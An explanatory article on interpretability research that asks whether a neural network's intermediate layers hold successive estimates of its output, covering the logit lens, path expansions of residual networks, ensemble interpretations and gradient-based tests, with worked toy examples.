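# Reading a neural network's intermediate layers as successive estimates of its output

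## What it means for a layer to hold an estimate of the output

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each computing on the result of the one before. In a network with residual connections, each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing that vector. Because the vector keeps the same length throughout, a researcher can take it from the middle of the network, apply the network's own output step, and get an answer. In language models, these answers tend to start out poor and improve with depth. Many researchers interpret this to mean that each layer holds an estimate of the final output, which the next layer improves. The literature calls this successive-estimates reading the iterative inference hypothesis. On the rival staged-computation reading, layers compute different things in turn, and a middle layer may hold no estimate of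 the output.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the evidence now comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

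The transformer starts by swapping each token for a vector, its embedding. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 numbers, and it passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes another vector of the same length, the update, and adds it. If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and F is the function that layer l computes, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

Every layer has its own F, with its own weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which at any depth equals the embedding plus all the updates so far. The stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

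The short equation omits the layer's two halves and F's dependence on the residual streams at earlier positions. The first half, attention, brings in information from those streams. The second half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write the halves out separately in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Each half takes in a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result to the stream, and the layer's update is the sum of the two results.

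After the last layer come three fixed steps. A final normalization rescales the vector. The unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, which is the dot product of the token's vector with the normalized stream. These scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

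where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A lead of 2 in logits makes a token about 7.4 times as probable as its rival. The result is the final distribution.

### Stopping at a middle layer

Since every layer only adds, the whole computation after layer l fits in one line, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write roughly as

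logits = Unembed(Norm(h(l) + all updates still to come)).

Setting the remaining updates to zero leaves Unembed(Norm(h(l))), which is a well-defined set of logits because h(l) has the length that the unembedding requires. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named it the logit lens. "Lens" has since become a general word for any method that decodes a middle-layer vector into scores over the vocabulary. *What do your logits know?* (2026) precisely describes the readout as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

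This hypothetical never arises in the trained network, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that decoding a middle layer will give a sensible answer. As nostalgebraist points out, one could build a network that computes the same function as GPT-2 but rotates the vector arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, but its middle layers would decode to nonsense. Two features of ordinary training make such a network less likely. When a layer only has to add something, the easy default is to leave the existing vector alone, so its format tends to persist unless there is a reason to change it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one.

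These tendencies leave plenty of room for exceptions, though. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can use the rest to store information for other layers, and a readout through the unembedding will largely miss that information.

### Five claims under one name

The idea of refinement is older than its use on language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed it for image classifiers in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, to explain why deleting or reordering layers in a residual network did so little damage. They argued that each unit estimates the same feature, rather than the network's output, throughout a group of layers, and that this estimate is right on average from the start while its scatter shrinks. In a 50-layer classifier, they found that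 the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups and that the scatter fell from block to block.

Later work mostly moved the target from features to the output itself, and people now use "iterative inference" for claims that differ a good deal in strength:

1. Something about the output is decodable from a middle layer.
2. The decoded distributions approach the final distribution as depth increases.
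3. Each update lowers the loss, meaning the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability.
4. All layers keep the estimate in one common format.
5. Later layers take the estimate as input and correct it.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy. A powerful enough decoder could compute the answer from largely unprocessed information, so its success may reflect the decoder as much as the layer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) states that "Decodability is a property of a reader", which here means the decoder.

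For claim 2 one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the KL divergence. With p for the final distribution and q for the readout,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)).

KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and it grows large when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. It is not a distance, because swapping p and q changes the value, and the divergences along a route through a third distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. A post by nostalgebraist first described the readout as jumping away from the input after one layer and then moving smoothly to the output. After a reader commented, nostalgebraist added a correction saying that this picture was misleading because KL divergence does not measure length along any path.

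Claim 3 concerns the true next token. The loss on a token is −ln p(true next token), so when a network ends up confidently wrong, its readouts can converge on the final distribution while the loss gets worse. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) builds on this claim by defining iterative inference as updates that move the vector in a direction that reduces the loss. A layer can meet this definition without using an existing guess.

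Claim 4 can fail while claim 1 holds. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six transformers that predict a label for each row of a table. Decoders trained separately for each layer did well even at early layers, but the model's original decoder did badly until its performance rose suddenly at some later layer. So the layers contained enough information for a good prediction before that information was in the format the output step uses. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) largely assumes claim 4. It treats the residual stream as a path through the space of token embeddings, where each point represents a distribution over tokens.

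Claim 5 is about mechanism. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) state that the input to each layer is already a guess at the model's output, and that the layer's function is to bring that guess closer to the actual next token. The other four claims concern what an observer can decode or which way the updates point. Only Claim 5 implies that if someone alters the guess, later updates should change to compensate.

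Evidence for the weaker claims is easily mistaken for support for claim 5. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of the reading, called "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers rank very common words highest and later layers replace most of them. The replacement alone does not show whether the later layers used the earlier word. Gupta and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they also run experiments that transplant activations from one prompt into another.

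### The staged-computation reading

The staged-computation reading, which Greff and colleagues argued against, is the older picture of deep learning, in which each layer builds a new level of representation from the previous one. Its modern form is looser. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) suggests four overlapping stages in language models. The model first joins word pieces into whole words and names, then builds up features of the context, turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the distribution. During the feature-building stage, the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction, while classifiers trained on the same layers get much better at extracting facts about the text, so the model is doing work there other than refining a draft of its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language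 Models* reports similar middle-layer contents, which it calls "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token".

Some of those contents are sub-results, values that the network computes on the way to the answer and that later layers use. To evaluate (4 + 17) * 2, a network might first compute 21. If a lens shows "21" at a middle layer and "42" at a later one, the 21 looks just like a wrong guess that was later corrected, even though it is a step in the calculation.

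Claim 1 holds on both readings, since a sub-result carries information about the output. Much of claim 2 is also compatible with both, because the logit lens at the last layer is the output step, so its readouts must eventually reach the final distribution in any network. The only disagreement about claim 2 is that, on the staged reading, the approach need not be gradual. For claim 3, the staged reading implies that the loss should fall over the whole depth of a trained network, but not necessarily at every layer. The staged reading is compatible with claim 4 but doesn't require it, since the last stage has to use the output's format while earlier stages may use whatever format suits the layers that come next. The main disagreement is over claim 5, because on the staged reading a later layer uses a middle-layer value as an ingredient.

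Balef and colleagues call the two hypotheses "non-competing", which seems right for a network as a whole. Jastrzębski and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in their image classifiers, where the early blocks changed the representation heavily and the later ones made small refinements. But for a particular layer and prompt, it still makes sense to ask whether the next layer corrects what that layer holds or builds on it.

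### Two layers that leave the same trace

A network with three tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream is enough to show why readouts alone can't answer that. Leave out normalization, and let the unembedding vectors be

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0).

Suppose the stream before the last layer is (2, 0). The logits are then 2, 0 and −2, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.87, B 0.12 and C 0.02. The last layer adds (−2, 2), which changes the stream to (0, 2) and the logits to 0, 2 and 0. B now has a probability of 0.79, and A and C have 0.11 each.

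The network appears to have predicted A first and then revised its prediction to B. The KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout drops from 1.48 to zero (with the arguments swapped, it would start at 1.56). If B is the true next token, the loss falls from 2.14 to 0.24. The format is the same before and after. So claims 1 to 4 hold for this step.

But different functions F could have produced the update. Here are two:

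- A correcting layer computes F(h) = (0, 2) − h. The rest of the context has fixed (0, 2) as the target, and the layer adds whatever is missing.
- A converting layer computes F(h) = h₁ · (−1, 1), where h₁ is the first coordinate of the stream. It takes the amount of A as a sub-result and turns it into the same amount of B.

Both give (−2, 2) on the input (2, 0), so any statistic computed from the readouts before and after is the same for both, no matter how good the lens is.

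Now change the first coordinate before the layer runs, and let the layer act on the altered stream.

| First coordinate before the layer | Output with the correcting layer | Output with the converting layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (unchanged) | B 0.79 | B 0.79 |
| 0 | B 0.79 | A, B and C 0.33 each |
| −2 | B 0.79 | A and C 0.47 each, B 0.06 |

The correcting layer reaches B from any starting point, so the guess A was not necessary. The converting layer depends on A because, when the first coordinate is zero, the layer adds nothing, the stream stays at (0, 0), and the output is uniform.

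A layer that adds (−2, 2) regardless of its input would leave the same trace again. If we set the first coordinate to zero before this layer, the stream ends at (−2, 2), with B and C tied at 0.50. In the ordinary run, the layer improves the estimate without using it. A stack of such layers, each adding its own independent evidence, would look very much like refinement through a lens.

Rushing and Nanda distinguish a component's direct effect on a token's logit from its full effect. The direct effect is the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector, ignoring normalization. It counts only what goes straight to the logits, and it is what a logit-lens readout measures. The full effect, which the intervention measures, also includes everything that later layers do with the component's output. In the example, the first coordinate has no direct effect on B because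 B's vector is (0, 1). Its full effect on B's logit is 0 with the correcting layer and 2 with the converting layer.

Setting a coordinate to zero is the simplest case of ablation, which means removing a component or direction, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. In a real model, one would ablate a direction, because single coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Zero is not always a neutral value, though. If the first coordinate were 2 on every prompt, it would carry no information, but later layers might still depend on it, and zeroing it would then break them. Belrose and colleagues therefore use mean ablation, which replaces a direction with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt,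 as in the last row of the table if another prompt had produced −2. Rushing and Nanda warn that any ablation may create a combination of activations that no input could produce, and that the model's response may then reflect that unnatural combination more than the role of the missing part.

Real models show the same split between what a lens displays and what the later layers use. *MicroLens* (2026) examined questions whose answer depends on which state Dallas is in. The word "Texas" was readable at the position of "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there for another state redirected the answer 92–98% of the time. "Texas" was just as readable at the last token in later layers, but swapping it there almost never changed the answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced the outputs of three components with those from a different prompt. The replacements moved a lens readout by amounts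 within 12% of each other, but their effects on the model's preference between answers differed by a factor of 7.4.

An intervention can also fail to distinguish the two readings because it changes too much of the state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* acknowledges that its own experiments have this problem, since the full state just before an output has to carry whatever the remaining layers need, and swapping it will change the output on either reading. The toy example avoids this by changing only one coordinate, for which the correcting and converting layers predict different outputs. In a trained network with thousands of dimensions, a researcher first has to find a direction with this property.

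## Path expansions: a deep network as many short routes

A layer's update can stay in the residual stream until the output step, or later layers can use it to compute further updates. A path expansion lists every route from input to output. In 2016 it became the basis for a claim that a deep residual network behaves like a large collection of shallow ones, which would explain why these networks still work after a layer is removed. Greff and colleagues explained the same robustness by successive estimates, an idea that is easy to confuse with this one.

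### Counting the routes

Let y₀ be the input to the first block, yᵢ the stream after block i, and fᵢ the function whose result block i adds. A block is whatever sits between one addition and the next, which in a transformer is half a layer. After two blocks,

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

If f₂ is linear, it acts on the two parts of its input separately:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)).

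The four terms correspond to four routes: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. If f₁(x) = 0.5x and f₂(x) = 0.2x, the first block multiplies its input by 1.5 and the second by 1.2, so together they multiply it by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1. Each further linear block doubles the number of terms, because every existing term can skip the new block or pass through it. So n blocks give 2ⁿ paths.

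This fails when a block is nonlinear. For example, if f₁ stays the same but f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1), the first block raises an input of x = 1 to 1.5, and the second adds 0.5, so the network outputs 2.0. But f₂ gives zero when applied separately to the two parts of its input, 1 and 0.5, so the four paths add up to only 1.5. The missing 0.5 belongs to no single path, because f₂ is nonzero only for the sum of the two parts.

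For a nonlinear network, then, 2ⁿ counts the routes through a diagram, and the output is not a sum of 2ⁿ separate functions. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the forward computation unrolls into the input plus one update per block, so the number of terms grows only linearly with depth. The exponential count is correct for the gradient, the set of derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. In the example, the network computes 3x − 1 near x = 1, so its slope is 3. The chain rule gives this slope as (1 + 0.5)(1 + 1) = 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5, with one term per path. But the second block's slope is 1 only because the first block has pushed the stream past the threshold, so even the gradient path that skips the first block depends on that block having run.

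The number of paths that pass through exactly k of n blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so path lengths cluster around n/2. With 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 of them. Attention increases the number of long paths, because a path can go through any one of several parallel heads in each layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count C(L, l) · Hˡ paths of length l in a network of L attention layers with H heads each. A network with six layers of two heads each has 12 paths of length one and 64 of length six.

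### The 2016 experiments

The claim about shallow networks comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They called the expanded diagram the unraveled view and studied how much the paths depend on one another. Their main test network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and was trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

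They first deleted single blocks from the trained network, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting a block had a noticeable effect only if the block reduced the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, tolerated deletions about as well as the 110-layer one.

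Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. Deleting a layer breaks VGG's only path but leaves a residual network with half of its paths. The two designs also differ in what each layer does to the vector it receives. Without skip connections, each layer replaces the vector, so after a deletion the next layer receives a vector in a format that didn't occur in training. With skip connections, the format largely persists. The format mismatch alone could explain VGG's collapse.

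Deleting several blocks at random made the error rise smoothly. With ten blocks gone it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for a complete network of this size. The paper describes this as a slight drop in performance, which seems generous, and reports a severe one after 20 deletions. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper's figure of one in a million is a slip.)

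Veit and colleagues then swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, except those that change the resolution. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the old order and the new. The error again rose smoothly as the disorder grew. This result is harder to reconcile with a strict hierarchy of features than the deletion results are, because some blocks now ran before blocks whose outputs they had always received in training.

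In the fourth experiment, Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient flows through paths of each length. They ran images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient through those blocks' functions, and used only the skip connections everywhere else. They took 1,000 measurements for each k and found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

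A simple model reproduces these numbers. Suppose every block a path goes through shrinks the gradient to 0.27 of its size. The total gradient from paths of length k is then proportional to C(54, k) × 0.27ᵏ, which peaks at 11 blocks, with more than 95% of the sum between 5 and 17. There are many longer paths, but their gradients are too small to add much to the sum.

The measurement is limited evidence of what the network computes. All 54 blocks ran on the forward pass, so each derivative depends on all the computation before it, as in the small example above. Multiplying gradient sizes by path counts also ignores direction, even though gradients from different paths can cancel. Finally, Veit and colleagues draw a conclusion about training from measurements of a finished network.

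In their last experiment, they trained a network from scratch, using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch of images, so that path lengths centred on 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained in full, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that training doesn't need the long paths. The result does show that a network can be trained without running all its blocks together. But each batch still passed through 23 nonlinear blocks in sequence, and treating these as a set of 11-block paths relies on a way of counting paths that fails for nonlinear blocks.

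Veit and colleagues also use path lengths to explain why deletion does so little harm. After d deletions from n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). For 54 blocks this gives:

| Blocks deleted | Paths of 5 blocks left | Paths of 11 blocks left | Paths of 17 blocks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

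A single deletion removes half of all paths but only a fifth of those at the length that carries the most gradient, which fits the first experiment well. According to the paper, many of the effective paths remain after ten deletions, but this is true mainly of the shortest ones.

### What "ensemble" means here

An ensemble in the usual sense is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. The average beats the typical member because the members' errors partly cancel. Paths in a residual network share weights. Each block lies on half of all paths, so changing its weights changes all of those paths. Training adjusts the network's total output and does not train any single path to predict on its own. Veit and colleagues write that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". They call behaviour ensemble-like if performance changes smoothly with the number of paths, a criterion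 that many other systems would meet.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, built a small attention model whose layers do form an ensemble. The model sees labelled examples and has to average the labels of the two that best match a query. The layers leave the examples unchanged, so every layer forms its prediction from the same material, and the output is the mean of the L predictions. Let A be the average squared error of one layer's prediction, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the mean is then exactly

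C + (A − C)/L.

The first part is error that the layers share, which adding layers does not remove. The second comes from their differences and shrinks in proportion to 1/L. If A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with sixteen. Through a lens, the layers' accumulating contributions would look like refinement. Peng and colleagues obtained this simple form by preventing layers from building on one another, which ordinary transformer layers can do.

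In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) reasoned that if depth helps mainly by supplying more paths, a shallower, wider network should work as well. To test this, they put several functions side by side in each block and kept the number of weights at 1.7 million. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the 110-layer network. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%. So a modest depth is enough for this task, but some sequential processing is necessary. These results don't show how the deep network works, however.

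Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find which points lie on a convex hull (the outer boundary of a set of points). They then tested paths one length at a time, computing the task output from a random sample of paths of that length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. In their theory, long paths do poorly because a path made only of attention averages over positions repeatedly, which quickly makes the vectors at different positions identical. They conclude that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. However, a path that predicts nothing alone may still correct the others' output, and testing paths in isolation can't detect that.

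### Expansions with a remainder

Two later papers try to make the expansion precise for nonlinear blocks. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's function by a constant λ and order the terms by the number of blocks involved. For an input z to the stack of blocks,

output = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …,

where the second sum runs over pairs with block i before block j. The first-order terms apply each block to the original input, as if it were the only one. A second-order term is not simply Fⱼ applied to the output of Fᵢ. It contains the derivative F′ⱼ, which measures how much block j's update changes when block i nudges its input. From the third order on there are also terms in which one block responds jointly to two earlier updates. A single line through the diagram can't represent these.

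About nᵏ/k! terms involve k blocks. If all terms are of similar size and do not cancel, setting λ = 1/n makes the total at order k shrink like 1/k! (1, 0.5, 0.17, 0.04 and so on). A very deep network would then be close to its input plus an average of one-block contributions. With λ = 1/√n, the total instead scales like n^(k/2)/k!, which for 100 blocks grows until about the tenth order and then falls.

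Dherin and Munn trained networks with both scalings on CIFAR-10, without normalization layers. At 100 blocks, accuracy was 87.5% with 1/n and 89.0% with 1/√n. At 1,000 blocks, it was 81.5% and 86.8%. They suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much, in which case the interactions between blocks are useful. Training can enlarge the Fᵢ and undo part of the scaling, so neither rate measures the terms of a trained network.

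The proof uses a Taylor series around the original input, so it needs smooth functions and small updates. Otherwise the series can give the wrong output, as it does for the thresholded block from earlier. If the input is x = 0.9 (at exactly 1 the slope is undefined), the first block raises the stream to 1.35 and the second adds 0.35, so the output is 1.70. But the second block is flat at zero around 0.9, so all its derivatives there are zero, and the series gives 1.35 however many terms it includes.

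In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep track of what such an expansion misses. A jet is a function's Taylor polynomial around a chosen base point. When a block receives a sum of several parts, they take a jet around each part, evaluate each jet at the full sum, and combine the results with weights that add up to one. Repeating this at every block and at the output step gives 2ᴸ explicit paths for L blocks, plus a remainder containing what the paths miss. If the blocks are linear, jets of first order or higher leave no remainder. In the thresholded example, the parts are 0.9 and 0.45, and the second block is flat around both, so the remainder contains that block's whole update of 0.35.

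Higher-order polynomials do not generally eliminate the remainder, and Chen and colleagues present the expansion as rewriting the computation rather than approximating it. They can recover max(0, x) almost everywhere with first-order jets, but the weights then depend on whether the parts add up to a positive number, so the parts still interact through the weights.

The logit lens is a simple case of their method, the zeroth-order jet of the output step around a middle-layer vector. Across three GPT-style models and 100 sentences, their richer lenses gave logits whose cosine similarity to the real ones, which compares direction and ignores size, was mostly between 0.85 and 1. These lenses used either a single base point or one per block, so the result does not test the version with 2ᴸ paths. The authors expect a large remainder when they isolate a single mechanism, such as predicting a token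 from only the one before it. They also show that the paths in the 2016 gradient experiment are terms of a derivative and "not independent computational input-output paths through the nonlinear network".

### From short paths to successive estimates

*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) noted that the path view and the successive-estimates view each explain why deleting a block does so little harm. Simple arithmetic shows why the experiment can't distinguish them. Suppose 20 blocks each remove a tenth of the remaining error. The final error is 0.9²⁰, or 12% of the original, and deleting any one block raises it to 13.5%. Suppose instead that 20 blocks each add an independent vote of equal weight. Deleting one removes a twentieth of the total. In both cases, the harm is mild and the same whichever block is deleted, and swapping two blocks changes nothing.

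The refining stack also shows that weak paths can matter a great deal together. Its expansion is

(1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 1 − 2 + 1.9 − 1.14 + …,

with the terms grouped by path length. Each two-block path contributes only 0.01, but there are 190 of them. If we kept only the input and the one-block paths, the error would come out as −1 instead of 0.12. So long paths can be individually negligible and still be what makes refinement work. In fact, claim 5, that later layers take the estimate as input and correct it, requires paths through at least two blocks. A network that really consisted of one-block paths would have no correction in it, since each block would respond only to the original input.

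Short paths are equally compatible with a division of labour, in which blocks add different pieces of the answer. One block could write evidence about grammar and another evidence about the topic, with neither using the other's output. Chen and colleagues found hints of this in language models. In OLMo-7B, the path through one MLP favours completing the current token with "-ing", and other MLPs favour other endings. In Llama-2-7B, two different MLPs promote "-ing", so their roles overlap. Removing these MLPs lowered the logits of the endings they promote.

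In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to distinguish averaging from refinement using language models' overall statistics. They fitted about 200 training results from the Chinchilla family of models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging independent errors would give −1. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers turn the stream by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and neighbouring updates point in nearly unrelated directions. Small residual networks trained to imitate a smooth, gradual transformation had an exponent of about −3 once training had converged, while those trained to imitate an irregular one had an exponent close to −1. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers in language models probably do similar work and reduce error by averaging.

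This is the best current evidence for the ensemble view, but it doesn't rule out layers correcting their predecessors' mistakes. The smooth networks also had an exponent near −1 before training converged, and Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They argue against a smooth path, where each layer continues in roughly the direction of the last, but a layer can correct its predecessor's mistakes without continuing in the same direction. They also allow that groups of layers may have different functions, with averaging inside each group. The network would then work in stages, with redundant layers within each stage.

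None of these measurements records the sign of the interaction between blocks. In the refining stack, every two-block path opposes the one-block path that feeds it, because the later block removes a tenth of what the earlier one added. If the later block amplified its input by a tenth instead, its two-block paths would be the same size, so the sizes that Veit and colleagues measured would not distinguish the two networks.

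## Whether each layer moves towards lower loss

If each layer improves an estimate, its update should point towards a better estimate. Researchers first tested this by examining features inside image classifiers, and later by examining the loss.

### Estimates of a feature

Greff and colleagues call their groups of layers stages. A stage is a run of blocks between two changes in the vector's size. Let a(k) be the value of a unit after block k, and A the unknown feature value that it is converging to. Their condition that the estimate is right on average is then

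E[a(k) − A] = 0.

If we subtract this condition for one block from the same condition for the next, A cancels, leaving E[a(k) − a(k−1)] = 0. Since a(k) − a(k−1) is block k's update, the updates must average zero.

Requiring a block's update to average zero over the dataset is a weak condition, because a block can meet it while replacing one feature with another. Suppose a unit measures brightness after one block and redness after the next. If both average zero over the dataset, so does the update. Batch normalization, a step inside each block that centres its values over a batch of images, pushes the updates towards a zero mean anyway.

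So most of the evidence has to come from the shrinking scatter, which Greff and colleagues measured over 5,000 images. Since A is unknown, such a test needs a substitute, and the obvious one is the value at the end of the stage. But almost any sequence appears to converge when measured against its own endpoint. If ten blocks each add an independent random number with a variance of 1, the variance of the difference from the endpoint falls from 10 to 9 to 8 and so on, even though no block has refined anything.

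They reproduce more direct evidence from other researchers, a visualization of the nine image patches that most strongly activate one filter in the first stage. After the first block, three patches are light sources and six are shiny reflections. After later blocks, eight are reflections, which does look like one feature becoming sharper.

Greff and colleagues also derive the best possible refining step. Suppose a block computes a fresh estimate H, with an error independent of the old estimate's error. The linear combination with the least variance is

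new a = a + T · (H − a), with T = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(H)),

where the variances are those of the errors. If they are 4 and 1, T is 0.8 and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, better than either alone. The update contains the old value with a minus sign, so it depends on what the stream already holds, as claim 5 requires. The correcting layer in the three-token example is the case T = 1. Highway networks, a relative of residual networks, have this formula built in, with T as a learned gate. Residual networks can learn it, but a zero average doesn't show that they have.

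### From features to the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced the unknown feature with something measurable. Let R(h) be the loss from applying the output step directly to a vector h. An update F changes this loss by

R(h + F) − R(h) = F · ∇R(h) + terms of order F².

The gradient ∇R(h) lists how fast the loss rises with each coordinate of h, and the dot is an inner product. A negative inner product means that the update points downhill. Adding up the changes from layer l to the end of a network with L layers gives

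R(h(L)) ≈ R(h(l)) + Σ Fⱼ · ∇R(h(j)),

where the sum runs over the remaining layers and Fⱼ is the update of layer j. The left side is the loss that training minimizes. Training therefore has a reason to make the inner products negative, and in this sense residual connections "encourage" iterative inference.

However, the argument only constrains the total change in loss. Readout losses of 10, 12, 11 and 3 at successive layers satisfy it, and so do 10, 8, 5 and 3. The rotated version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist imagined would have the same final loss as the real one, but its middle layers would decode to nonsense. The algebra doesn't guarantee that every term is negative, so if they all are in a trained network, that is an empirical finding.

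The approximation is also reliable only when updates are small. In the three-token example, with the stream at (2, 0) and B as the true token, the gradient is (0.85, −0.88). Its inner product with the update (−2, 2) is −3.47, but the loss falls by only 1.90, so the estimate has the right sign but is almost twice as large as the actual change.

### Two gradients that test different things

"The gradient of the loss at layer l" can mean two things. One is ∇R, where R(h) is the loss the readout would have if the network stopped at h. The other is ∇V, the gradient that training computes, where V(h) is the final loss when the remaining layers run from h. In an ordinary run, V equals the final loss at every layer, so it has no layer-by-layer improvement to add up, and the expansion above works only for R.

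A negative inner product with ∇R means the update improves the answer the network would give now. A negative inner product with ∇V means adding a little of the same update before the layer runs would improve the final answer. The three layers from the opening example show how far the two inner products can differ. Each is the last layer and makes the update (−2, 2) at (2, 0), and the true token is B. The cosine is the inner product divided by both vectors' lengths, so −1 means the update points directly against the gradient and 0 means it is perpendicular to the gradient.

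| Layer | ∇R | Cosine of update with ∇R | ∇V | Cosine of update with ∇V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | (0.85, −0.88) | −1.00 | (0, 0) | undefined |
| Converting | (0.85, −0.88) | −1.00 | (−0.21, −0.21) | 0 |
| Constant | (0.85, −0.88) | −1.00 | (0, −0.21) | −0.71 |

The cosine with ∇R is the same for all three, because it depends only on the stream and the update. For the correcting layer, ∇V is zero because the layer reaches the same endpoint whatever its input, so a layer that perfectly corrects its input would fail a test based on ∇V. For the converting layer, the two gradients have opposite signs in the first coordinate. Reducing A would improve the current readout but worsen the final answer, because the layer uses A to produce that answer.

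### Measurements on image classifiers

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10, including the 110-layer design that Veit and colleagues had used, and appear to have measured both gradients. Vectors from the first two stages of the 110-layer network are the wrong size for the final classifier, so the cosines for those blocks must come from ∇V. For a separate set of measurements on last-stage blocks, they attached the classifier directly, which gives ∇R. The cosines were negative with both methods.

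In the main measurements, the average cosine was negative at every block, on both training and validation images. In the two deeper networks it was more negative in the later blocks, and at the last block of the 110-layer network it was around −0.1. In two networks that had no extra convolutions between stages, the first few updates were up to twice as long as the vector they were added to. A first-order expansion is of little use for a step that large, so the negative cosines in those early blocks are weak evidence that the blocks reduced the loss.

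The later updates were short, and the accuracy of the attached classifier rose gradually over the last stage. Most of the newly correct images had been borderline, which Jastrzębski and colleagues defined as images whose classification would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability. In the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, the next block often corrected a borderline mistake. But as these blocks corrected mistakes, they increased the loss on images that the network already had right, and the loss on test images rose after the last block. This can happen even when the average cosine is negative, because that average counts every image equally and ignores the length of the step, whereas the average loss depends on how far each image moves.

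If the last block computes a general refinement step, running it again should help. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran it 20 more times, scaling down its output because the activations otherwise exploded. The training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss got worse. Accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images. A block that made every prediction more confident would explain both changes in loss, because the network was already right about nearly all its training images and was sometimes wrong on the test set. It wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy on the borderline images.

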